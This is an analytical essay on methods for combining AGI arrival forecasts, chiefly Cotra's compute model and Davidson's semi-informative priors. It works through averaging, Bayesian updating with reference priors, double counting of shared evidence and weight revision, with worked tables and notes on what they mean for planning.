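Researchers now have evidence about the requirement that is more informative than the absence of AGI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates the requirement by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. The project, a forecasting group known for its scenario AI 2027, considers this better evidence than comparisons with the brain, though it still rates the record of brain-based forecasts as surprisingly good.

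### Updating by judgement

Most forecasters who start from one view and revise it don't write down a likelihood. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said he takes a quantitative model's output and adjusts it slightly for important factors the model leaves out. In 2019, before he read Cotra's report, his median for transformative AI was around 2040. Some time after reading it, he had moved his median later and then partway back, to about 2045. His reasons for an earlier date were that weaker AI would speed up AI research and that models trained on short tasks might be enough. His reason for a later date was that he had underrated the delays from regulation and from making systems robust. He didn't say how many years each reason moved his median.

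A commenter later asked Shah whether anyone should update much on an argument that Shah had called kind of crazy. The commenter argued that however distant AGI is, people will produce some shaky argument for any given date, so finding one is weak evidence. Shah replied that someone who starts with only vague opinions can reasonably update a lot on a rough argument if it has some connection to reality. He gave Cotra's framework a "medium" probability of being generally good. In the formula, the commenter's point concerns the 1 − r term, the case in which the evidence would look the same whatever the date, and the two disagreed mainly about r.

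Karnofsky came closer to describing a Bayesian update. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he called Cotra's report a tool for updating from the view one would hold after considering conventional wisdom and perhaps semi-informative priors. By conventional wisdom he meant most people's feeling that such AI is nowhere close. His own median was around 2060, ten years later than Cotra's, and he said that both of them tend to adjust towards later dates because of a general burden of proof. He also thought the report gave people who already expected AI soon on other grounds no reason to change their minds. Because he didn't state conventional wisdom as a probability distribution, readers can't work out the likelihood behind his 2060 median.

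The AI Futures Project publishes both its models' output and its members' overall views, so readers can see how much the members adjust the output by judgement. In April 2025, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used two models to predict when an AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch also took part. By December the project was forecasting a related milestone, the full automation of an AI developer's coding.

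| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Median from the models | Overall median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | April 2025 | 2027 and 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | April 2025 | 2027 and 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | April 2025 | 2032 (one model only) | 2033 |
| Lifland | December 2025 | late 2030 | mid-2032 |

The forecasts in all four rows move later. Lifland's main reasons in December were mistakes and limitations in the model that he couldn't identify, and the chance that a shortage of data would slow progress more than the model assumes. He moved the median about a year and a half later, but the 90th percentile 23 years later, from 2062 to 2085. Averaging a forecast with a much broader one also moves the late end far more than the middle.

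Judgement sometimes made him less cautious. He raised the chance that superintelligence arrives less than three years after automated coding from 43% to 60%, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had the opposite intuition about dates. He felt that automated coding was no more than five years off, earlier than the model's estimate. Although his intuitions had served him well over the past decade, he mostly went with the model. He also thinks a detailed model is worth using only after considering simpler questions, such as whether AGI is possible and whether serious experts expect it. He uses these broad considerations to decide whether to consult the model at all, and doesn't multiply them into its output.

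In 2026 the project moved part of this judgement into the model. Each author assigns weights to three methods of predicting when AI will automate coding, and the model uses the weights to combine the predictions into one forecast. Readers can now see how much each author relies on each method, although the weights are still opinions.

### Can anyone check these steps?

An unexplained adjustment is hard to criticise. Lifland's year-and-a-half adjustment covers both unknown errors and data shortages, so a reader who expects no data shortage can't tell how much to subtract. Adjustments also let a forecaster return to the date she had in mind before she built the model. Explicit models are easier to correct than hunches because people can check them for specific errors. Lifland and Jurkovic later reported a bug in their published code that had overstated how much AI would speed up research and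 shifted one model's median by about nine months.

The explicit models contain plenty of hunches too. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of its parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The update formula also depends on a guess at r and a reconstruction of q, but it lets a critic replace either number with her own and see how the result changes.

Some evidence suggests that Lifland's judgement helped. In April 2025 his overall median was 2030, while his models gave medians of 2027 and 2028. A month later, after feedback, he corrected the models and their medians moved to 2029 and 2030. In December he wrote that his original instinct to forecast a later date looked right. This compares his forecast with his own corrected models, not with the actual date, so it shows that he was right to distrust the early versions but is little evidence of when automated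 coders will arrive.

A forecaster who updates by judgement can still open the update to criticism by working out the likelihood ratio it implies. The forecaster who went from 11% to 30% for AGI by 2050 after reading Cotra may not be able to say why she stopped at 30%, but she can report that she treated Cotra's evidence as 3.5 times as probable if AGI arrives by 2050 as if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the brain comparisons would have looked much the same in either case can then argue for a ratio close to 1, and someone impressed by the record of compute forecasts can argue for 10.

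## How much does the choice change near-term and long-tail probabilities?

We can treat the two forecasts introduced at the start as forecasts of the same event and divide the future into four periods. The forecaster starts from Davidson's semi-informative prior, p, and updates it on Cotra's compute model, M. The update also requires a reference prior, q, which represents what Cotra believed before she compared AI with brains. The q in this first calculation is invented. For simplicity, we assume the forecaster is certain that the compute model is sound (r = 1), so the update formula reduces to p × M/q, rescaled.

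| Period | p (%) | M (%) | q (%) | M/q | p × M/q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 2030 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 0.80 | 4.80 | 7.5% |
| 2030 to 2050 | 5 | 39 | 20 | 1.95 | 9.75 | 15.3% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 9 | 31 | 20 | 1.55 | 13.95 | 21.9% |
| After 2100 or never | 80 | 22 | 50 | 0.44 | 35.20 | 55.3% |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | | 63.70 | 100% |

Cotra's evidence nearly doubled the probability of the second period, from 20% to 39%, so the forecaster nearly doubles her own 5%. It more than halved the probability of the last period, so her 80% becomes 35.2. The products add up to 63.7 rather than 100, so she divides each by 63.7 to get the last column. Her cumulative probabilities are 8% by 2030, 23% by 2050 and 45% by 2100.

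With equal weights, the average for 2050 is half of 47% plus half of 11%, or 29%. The next table calculates averages and updates with other weights and other reference priors. Every update uses r = 1.

| Method | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | After 2100 or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson alone | 6% | 11% | 20% | 80% |
| Cotra alone | 8% | 47% | 78% | 22% |
| Linear average, equal weights | 7% | 29% | 49% | 51% |
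| Linear average, 0.64 Cotra and 0.36 Davidson | 7% | 34% | 57% | 43% |
| Logarithmic average, equal weights | 9% | 26% | 47% | 53% |
| Update, q equal across the four periods | 2% | 11% | 23% | 77% |
| Update, q = 10, 20, 20 and 50% | 8% | 23% | 45% | 55% |
| Update, q = Davidson's prior | 8% | 47% | 78% | 22% |
| Update, q even over the 1,000 years from 2021 | 22% | 66% | 91% | 9% |

The weights 0.64 and 0.36 are the Epoch AI staff's, rescaled to the two main models.

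The four updates use the same two forecasts and the same formula, yet the probability of arrival by 2050 ranges from 11% to 66% and the long-tail mass from 77% to 9%. A linear average would stay between 11% and 47% for 2050, and between 22% and 80% for the tail, whatever the weights. With the staff's weights, the 2050 figure ranges from 20% for the most sceptical respondent to 44% for the most convinced. The example supports Epoch AI's warning that the method matters more than the weights, though most of the spread comes from a choice within one method.

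Neither extreme row is very believable. A reference prior that is equal across the four periods gives a 25% chance of arrival by 2030 and 50% by 2050 before any evidence about the brain or compute prices is considered. Cotra's 47% is then weak evidence against arrival by 2050, whereas under the thousand-year version it is overwhelming evidence for arrival by then. Both priors can be described as "flat", which is a good reason not to treat flatness as a neutral default.

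### When an update leaves the range of its inputs

In the equal-across-periods row, two forecasts of 6% and 8% for 2030 combine to give 2%. That looks like a mistake, and a simpler case shows where it comes from. Two people who both know that a die is fair each give a one in six chance that it lands on six. Multiplying their odds gives 1:5 times 1:5, or 1:25, which is about 4%. This is wrong because it treats each person as having started from even odds between "six" and "not six" and then found evidence against a six. If they started from equal odds on all six faces, neither has reported any evidence, and the combined probability stays at one in six.

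Similarly, the equal reference prior assigns 25% to the years to 2030, so a probability of 8% looks like strong evidence against early arrival and lowers a prior that was already low. With a reference prior of 10% for that period, 8% is hardly evidence.

A combined probability can reasonably fall outside the range of the reported ones. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) study rules for updating on other people's probabilities, and show that under the rules they favour, a person's credence can end up higher than anything her peers reported. They call this synergy. They argue that it is desirable and that rules without it are worse, though they concede that it may look like a defect at first. This is easiest to see when the reports rest on separate evidence, because two independent reasons to believe something should count for more than one. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024),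 a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, explains that for opinions about objective chances, multiplying odds (a method philosophers call upco) in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

To see when synergy appears in the tail, it is enough to consider two possibilities, arrival by 2100 and no arrival by 2100. Davidson's odds of no arrival are 80:20, or 4, and Cotra's are 22:78, or 0.28. The updated odds are 4 × 0.28 divided by the reference prior's odds of no arrival.

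| Tail in the reference prior | Tail after the update |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 22% | 80% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 80% | 22% |
| 90% | 11% |

If Cotra began with a tail of 22%, her evidence left it alone, and the forecaster keeps Davidson's 80%. If Cotra began at 80%, her evidence cut the tail to 22%, and the forecaster ends there too. Any starting point between those two gives an answer between them. A starting point outside them gives an answer outside them, on the opposite side. (The 50% row differs slightly from the 55% in the main table because the shortcut ignores how the evidence varies within the century.)

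A forecaster who can't reconstruct Cotra's reference prior exactly might still be confident that it gave advanced AI a 22% to 80% chance of arriving this century. Cotra presumably thought this less likely before she had a model of how it could happen, and she is unlikely to have been more sceptical than a forecast that ignores the technology. These bounds would rule out the extreme results but leave the whole range that averaging allows.

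Uncertainty about whether the model is sound moves the updated forecast back towards Davidson's. With the invented reference prior, lowering r from 1 to 0.64 gives 7% by 2030, 17% by 2050 and 33% by 2100, and the tail grows from 55% to 67%. Giving Cotra's forecast a weight of 0.64 in a linear average produces a tail of 43%. Both calculations use 0.64 for trust in her model, but their results differ because the average includes her forecast unchanged, while the update uses only the evidence in it.

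### The far end of an average

For dates far ahead it is easier to track the probability that the event has not happened yet. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) writes the linear average in this form, called a survival curve. If w is the weight on Cotra, and S is the chance that AGI has not arrived by year t:

S(t) = w × S_Cotra(t) + (1 − w) × S_Davidson(t)

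At 2100, with w = 0.64, Cotra's forecast contributes 0.64 × 22 = 14 points to the tail probability and Davidson's contributes 0.36 × 80 = 29. Davidson's forecast therefore supplies two-thirds of the tail with about a third of the weight, and its share grows at later dates because Cotra's tail probability falls while Davidson's stays high.

This limits how early the average's upper percentiles can fall. The 90th percentile is the year when S drops to 10%, and Davidson's term alone keeps S above 10% until his own curve falls to 10%/0.36, or about 28%. In his calendar-year version, with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 64 failures already counted, the chance that the next m years all fail is 363/(363 + m). This chance reaches 28% after about 944 years, so the average's 90th percentile cannot come before about 2964, however early Cotra's dates are. The earliest possible year is about 3472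 if Davidson gets half the weight and about 2383 if he gets a fifth. If he gets a tenth or less, his term no longer sets a limit.

Epoch AI's figure of 3022 is close to the middle one, though it comes from five models and different curves. Settling whether the compute model's median is 2040 or 2050 would do little to improve such a figure, because the 90th percentile depends almost entirely on the weight and on the shape of a tail that Davidson chose without strong intuitions about it. The median, by contrast, does respond to Cotra's dates. It falls just after 2100 with equal weights and in the mid-2080s with the staff's weights.

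This result may be too wide. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) proves that a linear average is at least as spread out as its least spread-out member, and that it is too spread out if the members are already well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as the forecasts imply. But forecasts are often too narrow in practice, and the paper suggests that this helps explain why linear averaging works well. So a forecaster has some reason to welcome the extra width if she thinks both reports are overconfident, but not if she thinks each has its uncertainty about right.

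Forecasters can also average the dates at which each forecast reaches a given probability, instead of the usual method of averaging the probabilities at each date. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) calls the usual method vertical averaging and the alternative horizontal averaging, and proposes averaging at an angle between them. Horizontal averaging generally gives a narrower forecast, which can be too narrow if the individual forecasts are.

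Averaging dates works badly for these two forecasts. Cotra's median is 2052, and the median of Davidson's calendar-year version is 2383. The equal average of the two is about 2218, over a century later than the median from averaging probabilities. One very late date can move an average of dates by centuries, whereas each forecast can add no more than its weight to an average of probabilities. And if AGI may be impossible, some percentiles have no date to average.

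The tail also depends on which of Davidson's inputs the forecaster accepts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that his framework generally gives later dates than inside-view models but that the gap narrows substantially under some settings. (It puts the framework's central estimates around mid-century or earlier, which does not match Davidson's own 20% by 2100.) His low and high cases put 95% and 65% on arrival after 2100 or never. Averaging each equally with Cotra's forecast gives a tail of 59% or 44%, compared with 51% in the central case. His full range of inputs therefore moves the average's tail by 15 points, less than the gap between several of the updates above. The review describes the framework as useful mainly as a check on errors that inside-view models may share, and less for its specific outputs.

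### If AGI might be impossible

The last period in the example combines arrival after 2100 with no arrival ever. By 2020, Davidson's weight on AGI being impossible was about 12%, and Cotra's 10% probability that none of her anchors is enough could also be read as "never". On that reading, Davidson's 80% divides into 68% for later arrival and 12% for never, and Cotra's 22% divides into 12% and 10%.

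A linear average of the two forecasts also averages their probabilities of "never", using the same weights. With the staff weights, the result is 0.64 × 10% + 0.36 × 12%, or just under 11%, so the probability of arrival levels off at about 89% and the average has no 90th percentile.

An update treats "never" as one more hypothesis. If the forecaster returns to an equal reference prior, but now over five possibilities with 20% each, she gets 3% by 2030, 17% by 2050 and 36% by 2100, with a combined tail of 64%. The tail was 77% under four equal periods, although neither input forecast has changed. Splitting one row in two raised the reference prior's tail from 25% to 40%, which made Cotra's 22% tail stronger evidence for arrival this century.

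A zero probability affects an update much more than an average. If Cotra's 10% means "not this century, but later", her model gives no probability to "never". With r = 1, the update also gives "never" zero probability, whatever Davidson's prior gave it, while an equal average would keep 6%. Ruling out "never" is an extreme conclusion to draw from a model that was not meant to address that question, and the simplest protection is to keep r below 1. For instance, with Davidson's prior as the reference and r = 0.64, about 4% remains on "never".

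Davidson also shows that the weight on impossibility depends on how optimistic the forecaster was to begin with. He tests an initial weight of 20%, twice his central value, using calendar-year trials.

| First-trial probability | Weight on "impossible" by 2020 | AGI by 2036, no initial weight | AGI by 2036, 20% initial weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
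| 1/100 | 29% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 12% | 7.9% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 18% | 5.9% |

A forecaster who expected AGI quickly should be surprised by 64 years of failure, and if she allowed that AGI might be impossible, much of her probability shifts to that possibility. In the last row, she ends up assigning a lower probability to AGI by 2036 than a forecaster who started with a first-trial probability of 1/50. Davidson takes these large shifts as a strong reason to prefer first-trial probabilities below 1/20. In his preferred range, the effect is modest.

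### The inputs are out of date

These figures are from 2023, and part of the first period has already passed. A forecaster starting now has to remove the probability in each forecast for the years that went by without AGI, then rescale the rest.

The published figures don't break down the probability up to 2030 by year. Suppose that 3 points of each forecast covered the years to the end of 2026, and that AGI has not arrived by then. Dividing the remaining 97 points by 0.97 turns Davidson's row into 3, 5, 9 and 82%, and Cotra's into 5, 40, 32 and 23%. An equally weighted average now gives 4% by 2030, 27% by 2050 and 47% by 2100, with a tail of 53%. The tail has risen by less than two points, but the probability for 2030 has fallen from 7% to 4% because fewer years remain in which AGI could arrive.

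Using 3 points for both forecasts keeps the example simple, because they then predicted the failure equally well. If one had given those years much more probability than the other, its weight should also fall.

Since 2020, AGI has not arrived, but computation and algorithms have improved faster than Cotra assumed, which would bring many of her dates forward. The 2030 column therefore shows how the methods behave but is a poor guide to the chance of AGI by 2030.

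### Which decisions depend on which part

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that planning should consider the whole distribution of dates. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he says he thinks the disagreement among well-informed people means no one is justified in giving a narrow range of dates. He suggests that a simple mixture of three experts' distributions would be a reasonable choice. This is a linear average, and it suits his case better than it suits Cotra and Davidson, because his experts were all giving their overall views.

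His own distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038, about a one in five chance within five years, and an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress, so his target differs somewhat from Cotra's. The distribution is broad by most standards, as he says, but it puts only about 10% on dates more than a century away, compared with 51% after 2100 in the equal average above. No weighted average of Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts could reproduce it, because it puts more probability on early dates than either of them does and less on distant dates.

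Some precautions, such as a government's emergency plan, are useful only if AI arrives soon, so their value is roughly proportional to the probability of early arrival. Raising the probability for 2030 from 2% to 8%, as in the main table, makes such a plan about four times as valuable. Ord recommends that governments, civil society and academics hedge more against early arrival than they do now, and put somewhat more effort into it than the probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then.

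A slow project, by contrast, fails if AI arrives first. Ord's example is writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real impact. He gives AI a one in five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. In the table, a project that pays off in 2030 has a 98% chance of being in time under one update and 92% under another. An author can ignore a difference of that size, but the corresponding chances of AI arriving first, 2% and 8%, change the value of the emergency plan fourfold.

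The choice of method matters a great deal for work that pays off over decades. A new research field, institution or movement that would reach its full effect around 2050 has an 89% chance of doing so before advanced AI arrives under the equal-across-periods update, 71% under the equal average and 53% if Cotra's forecast replaces the prior. The 2050 column is also relevant to Open Philanthropy's choice between targeted grants and slow, broad ones.

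The tail beyond 2100 affects fewer choices, mainly whether to plan for a long future without advanced AI and how much to value institutions that would still be useful then. With a tail of either 43% or 55%, it is worth preparing for arrival both before and after 2100. A tail of 9% would change that, but anyone who got that figure from an update should check the reference prior before acting on it. Ord points out that later arrival also means a less familiar world, with different leading companies, governments and technology. Plans tied closely to present conditions therefore lose value as probability moves to later dates, even if they would be finished in time.

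In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), recorded in July, Ord says common mistakes include treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual and choosing the plan that minimises regret over the one that does the most good. A range as wide as the one in the main table could lead a planner to make either mistake.

A commenter on Ord's post argued that most people should still concentrate on early arrival, because fewer people are working on the problem now, early arrival is riskier, and work aimed at it tends to remain useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true. If that is right, a planner deciding how to divide her effort would multiply each period's probability by how much her work could achieve in it. A difference of a few percentage points in the first row could then matter more than a much larger disagreement about what happens after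 2100.

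## Is the same evidence counted twice?

The update formula requires the compute model's evidence to be separate from the evidence behind the prior, but here the two overlap. Davidson built part of his prior from Cotra's draft report, and both he and Cotra allowed for the fact that nobody had built AGI by 2020.

### What the prior takes from the compute model

Davidson's central calendar-year and researcher-year trials use nothing from Cotra's model, but his compute trials share five inputs with it. The estimate of the brain's speed comes from Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of both Davidson and Cotra at Open Philanthropy.

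| Input | Use in Davidson's compute trials | Use in Cotra's model |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the brain, about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second | Gives the computation of a human lifetime and of a two-week test run | Lifetime anchor |
| Computation performed during evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP | Median requirement in one variant, upper mark in another | Evolution anchor |
| Price of computation | Falls 10¹¹-fold from 1956 to 2020, then another 100-fold by 2036 | Sets how much computation a developer can afford |
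| Spending on the largest training run | High case of $100 billion by 2036, from the top of Cotra's forecast | Sets how much computation a developer can afford |
| OpenAI's analysis of image-recognition algorithms | Exchange rate between research effort and computation | Rate at which better algorithms cut the requirement |

Epoch AI notes that compute trials assume larger training runs are a key driver of progress, and the same claim is central to Cotra's report. According to Astral Codex Ten, the claim has held up well since 2020, but it is still only one reason to expect AGI sooner, even though it appears in both reports.

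### Three variants built on biology

When he doesn't use biological evidence, Davidson derives the chance that one compute trial produces AGI from his researcher-year trials, using the exchange rate in the table. He also tries three variants based on the brain and evolution.

The lifetime variant gives a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a brain performs in 30 years, or 10²⁴ FLOP. It starts counting from the amount of computation one dollar bought in 1956. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so by 2020 developers had reached about a third of the 30-year amount without producing AGI. Those failures cut the chance of success at each further step up in computation roughly in half.

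The evolutionary variant gives a 50% chance of AGI by 10⁴¹ FLOP, but it counts failures only from 10²¹ FLOP onward. Davidson assumes that the first AGI will use at least as much computation as a brain and that its developers will have to run it for two weeks to fix bugs, which takes 10²¹ FLOP. On these assumptions, failures to build AGI with less computation are not evidence of how hard it is to build.

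This calculation has the same form as the calendar-year one, which gave 16/379. GPT-3 had covered 2.5 of the 20 orders of magnitude between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹. A $100 million run in 2036, at the lower prices, would cover another 3.3, so the chance of AGI by then is 3.3/(20 + 2.5 + 3.3), or 13%. A $100 billion run would instead cover 6.3, making the chance 22%.

The log-uniform variant spreads the probability evenly over the same orders of magnitude, with 20% set aside for requirements beyond evolution's.

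| Variant | $100 million run by 2036 | $100 billion run by 2036 | Equal weight on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without biology | 7% | 13% | 11% |
| Lifetime | 8.9% | 16% | 12% |
| Evolutionary | 13% | 22% | 18% |
| Log-uniform | 15% | 29% | 22% |
| Davidson's average | 11% | 20% | 15% |

The 11% without biology looks slightly high, since the average of 7% and 13% is 10%. In a footnote, Davidson gives 9.5%.

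He could have combined the lifetime estimate with the later start. That would have implied a 50% chance of AGI within three orders of magnitude and a 30–50% chance by 2036, which he considered too confident for such speculative assumptions. He doesn't literally believe any of the biological hypotheses, and he says using them "departs somewhat from the spirit of the report". He kept them because they gave results broadly similar to his other methods, which he took as a sign of robustness. He settled on 15% for compute trials, then lowered it to 13% after allowing for fewer virtual successes.

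The similar results are reassuring for someone who uses Davidson's report alone, but they also mean that its prior already contains some of Cotra's evidence, so updating it on her report would count that evidence twice.

### How large is the overlap?

Davidson suggests giving the three kinds of trial equal weight. With 4% for calendar years, 8% for researcher-years and 13% for computation, the average is about 8% by 2036. Replacing the 13% with about 10%, for computation without biology, brings the average to about 7%. Leaving out compute trials altogether brings it to 6%. (The last two averages are original calculations, not Davidson's.)

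Biology matters somewhat more in the mixture behind Davidson's headline figure. He gives 10% of the initial weight to the lifetime variant, 15% to the evolutionary one and only 5% to compute trials without biology. He assumes a $1 billion training run by 2036, and interpolating between his spending cases gives these variants probabilities of roughly 11%, 16% and 9%. After the weights are adjusted for the failure to build AGI by 2020, the whole mixture gives about 7.4%, close to the 7.5% he reports. The two biological variants contribute about half of that. Moving their weight to compute trials without biology lowers the total to about 6%. This calculation is also original and approximate.

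Two forecasts that share an input can err in opposite directions. Suppose the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, 100 times Carlsmith's estimate. Cotra's lifetime requirement then rises 100-fold, which delays its forecast date by about five years on her early trends. In Davidson's evolutionary variant, the starting point moves from 10²¹ to 10²³ FLOP, so almost none of the past failures count. If the evolution estimate stays the same, the chance of AGI by 2036 with a $100 million training run rises from 13% to 15%.

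The price forecast is a more serious shared risk. If computation becomes ten times cheaper by 2036 instead of 100 times, the 13% falls to 9%, and Cotra's dates move later too.

### When counting the absence of AGI twice does harm

Suppose a woman has lost her keys and thinks they are equally likely to be in the kitchen or the car. She glances around the kitchen, which would reveal them half the time if they were there, and doesn't see them. The probability that they are in the kitchen falls from 50% to 33%. If she forgets that she has already counted that glance and counts it again, she gets 20%, although she has learned nothing new. But if she had searched thoroughly enough to rule out the kitchen, counting the search twice would do no harm, because the probability would already be zero.

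Removing past years from an arrival-date distribution is like the thorough search. If AGI did not arrive by 2020, every date up to then has a probability of zero, and the relative probabilities of later dates stay the same. A forecaster can remove those years from Davidson's distribution, from Cotra's and again from the combination without changing the answer.

The forecaster needs the whole distribution. Davidson's 4.6% by 2036 already assumes no AGI by the end of 2025. Someone who sees only that figure might mistakenly think it still includes some probability for 2021 to 2025, remove five-sixteenths of it, and arrive at about 3%.

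Developers might have enough computation and still fail to build AGI, so its absence so far makes low compute requirements less probable without ruling them out.

The earlier example spread probability evenly over 20 orders of magnitude and assumed a 50% chance that developers fail even with enough computation. In that example, counting the absence of AGI once lowers the probability that the computation requirement has already been met from 28% to 17%. Counting it again lowers the probability to 9%. The second reduction is an error, and it understates the chance that AGI needs only better methods or data rather than a larger training run.

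The same mistake is possible with Davidson's trials. His 1/364 chance of AGI in 2021 already accounts for the 64 failures. Treating 1/364 as a first-trial probability and counting the failures again gives 1/428, which lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%. The drop is small because he considers the failures weak evidence. In the lifetime variant, where they are much stronger evidence, the same mistake would lower the probability of AGI with a $100 million run from about 9% to about 6%.

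Cotra's discount for low compute requirements is based partly on the lack of any massive economic effect from AI, which Davidson's prior doesn't count. Removing her whole discount to avoid double counting would therefore discard that evidence too.

### Effects on an average and on an update

Suppose two newspapers report that a minister will resign, and a reader who started at even odds thinks either report alone would triple the odds. If the papers have separate sources, she should triple the odds twice, which gives 9 to 1, or 90%. If both papers spoke to the same official, the second report adds nothing and she should stay at 3 to 1, or 75%. Averaging the 75% she would get from each paper gives 75% in both cases, which is right if the papers share a source and too low if they don't.

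When forecasts share evidence, their average doesn't become more extreme, but their agreement becomes less informative. The two forecasts for 2030 looked almost identical, at 8% and 6%. Counting only calendar years as trials gives about 3% (10/373), so part of the match comes from the growing inputs that Davidson added, including the computation he took from Cotra.

Because Cotra and Davidson share evidence, the weights also understate how much the average depends on brain and evolution estimates. With weights of 0.64 on Cotra and 0.36 on Davidson, these estimates support about 73% of the average rather than 64%, since about a quarter of Davidson's share rests on the biological variants.

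An update multiplies the evidence, so it is more exposed to double counting. The next table shows original calculations for arrival by 2036. Interpolating between Cotra's figures for 2030 and 2050 gives a probability of about 20% by 2036, while the invented reference prior used earlier (10, 20, 20 and 50% across the four periods) gives about 16%. Her evidence therefore favours arrival by 2036 by a factor of about 1.3.

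| Prior for 2036 | Prior | Equal average with Cotra | Update on Cotra |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds of trial | 8% | 14% | 10% |
| Biology removed | 7% | 13.5% | 9% |
| Compute trials removed | 6% | 13% | 8% |
| Calendar years only | 4% | 12% | 5% |

If the brain evidence belongs to Cotra's model, using 10% counts it twice, and 9% is closer to right. If all the evidence about computation belongs there, 8% is closer. In this example, the overlap makes the updated probability of early arrival one or two percentage points too high. The choice of reference prior mattered far more, moving the 2050 figure from 11% to 66%.

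The overlap matters less for later dates, and a forecaster mainly interested in whether AGI arrives this century can almost ignore it. Before any allowance for AGI being impossible, calendar-year trials alone give about 8% by 2050 and 18% by 2100, compared with 11% and 20% in Davidson's full forecast.

### Removing the overlap

The simplest way to avoid double counting is to base the prior only on calendar-year trials, which gives a 4% chance of advanced AI by 2036. These trials use no figures on computation, so Cotra's evidence about computation is counted only once. The start date should stay at 1956, because Davidson chose the alternative, 2000, using Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power.

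The drawback of a calendar-year prior is that it treats 2026 as no more promising than a year with a tiny fraction as many researchers. The growth of the field doubles Davidson's estimate, and Cotra's model doesn't count researchers, so using calendar years discards useful evidence along with the evidence that overlaps. Davidson gave calendar years only a third of the weight partly because the other trial definitions use more information about what goes into AI research.

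Alternatively, the forecaster can list every piece of evidence and use it once. The record of past technologies and the growth in researchers would go into the prior, while the brain, evolution, prices, spending and algorithms would go into the compute model. The prior would then use only calendar-year and researcher-year trials, which give a probability of about 6% by 2036 when weighted equally. Readers can remove the compute trials by setting their weight to zero in Davidson's online tool.

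This keeps more of the evidence but takes more work, and some items are hard to assign. For example, the absence of AGI belongs in the prior and the absence of large economic effects belongs in the compute model, but Cotra made a single discount for both. The forecaster would have to estimate how much of that discount to keep.

A forecaster cannot list everything the two reports share. Davidson thanks Cotra for comments on his work, and he says he sometimes adjusted his inputs after judging whether the resulting probabilities were reasonable. Cotra's report may have influenced those judgements, and a table of inputs would not show that influence. The problem is greater for a forecaster who replaces Cotra's model with Davidson's own 2023 extension of it.

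## How should the weights change as new evidence comes in?

A forecaster who weights two models by how likely each is to be right should change the weights when evidence favours one of them. Davidson does this with a hyperprior, a set of initial weights on several models that the forecaster revises according to how well each one predicted the evidence. He originally thought the revision was optional and that fixed weights might even be better, but the argument for revising them changed his mind.

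### The red button

Davidson imagines a red button that may or may not work. If it works, each press has a 50% chance of making a popping sound. If it doesn't, no press ever makes one. Alex gives each possibility 50% and never changes those weights.

Alex gives the button a 50% chance of ever making a sound, because a working button is bound to make one eventually. He gives the first press a 25% chance, which is half of 50%, and he keeps that 25% for the second and third presses even if the earlier ones are silent. The chance of three silent presses is then 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%, so the chance of a sound within three presses is 58%. This is a contradiction, because 58% is higher than the 50% he gave for the button ever making a sound.

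Anyone who notices that Alex's prices are inconsistent can make a guaranteed profit from him. She sells him a ticket for 58 cents, the price he calculates press by press, that pays a dollar if the button sounds within three presses. She also buys a ticket from him for 50 cents that pays a dollar if the button ever sounds. Alex is now down 8 cents. If the button sounds within three presses, the two payments cancel, and if it never sounds, neither ticket pays, so he is still down 8 cents. If it first sounds on the fourth press or later, he also owes a dollar.

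Revising the weights removes the contradiction. A silent press is twice as likely from a broken button as from a working one, so the probability that the button works falls from 1/2 to 1/3 after one silent press and to 1/5 after two. Alex should therefore give the three presses a 25%, 17% and 10% chance of making a sound, each assuming the earlier presses were silent. Together these imply a 44% chance of a sound within three presses, which matches half of the 87.5% chance for a working button.

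The same problem arises with years instead of presses. A forecaster who gives two AGI forecasts fixed weights gets one probability of arrival by the end of 2022 if she averages them over 2021 and 2022 together, and a different one if she averages them for 2021 and then again for 2022.

### What revision does to Davidson's estimates

Davidson tested pairs of rules, giving each rule a starting weight of 50%. One rule in every pair was the calendar-year rule with a first-trial probability of 1/300, which gives a 4.2% probability of AGI by 2036. All the compute rules below assume heavy spending on training.

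| Rule paired with calendar years | AGI by 2036, fixed weights | AGI by 2036, revised weights | Weight on the paired rule by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years, central inputs | 6.1% | 5.9% | 44% |
| Compute, lifetime variant | 10% | 8.6% | 38% |
| Compute, aggressive inputs | 13% | 8.3% | 23% |
| Compute, evolutionary variant | 13% | 14% | 55% |

The aggressive compute rule gives 22% on its own. Its weight falls from 50% to 23% because it made AGI by 2020 very likely. The table implies that it gave only about a 25% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2020, compared with 82% (299/363) under the calendar-year rule.

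The evolutionary variant starts counting failures so late that it gave AGI almost no chance of arriving by 2020. Because AGI did not arrive by then, this variant gains weight. The calendar-year rule gave AGI an 18% chance, so it loses a few points of weight.

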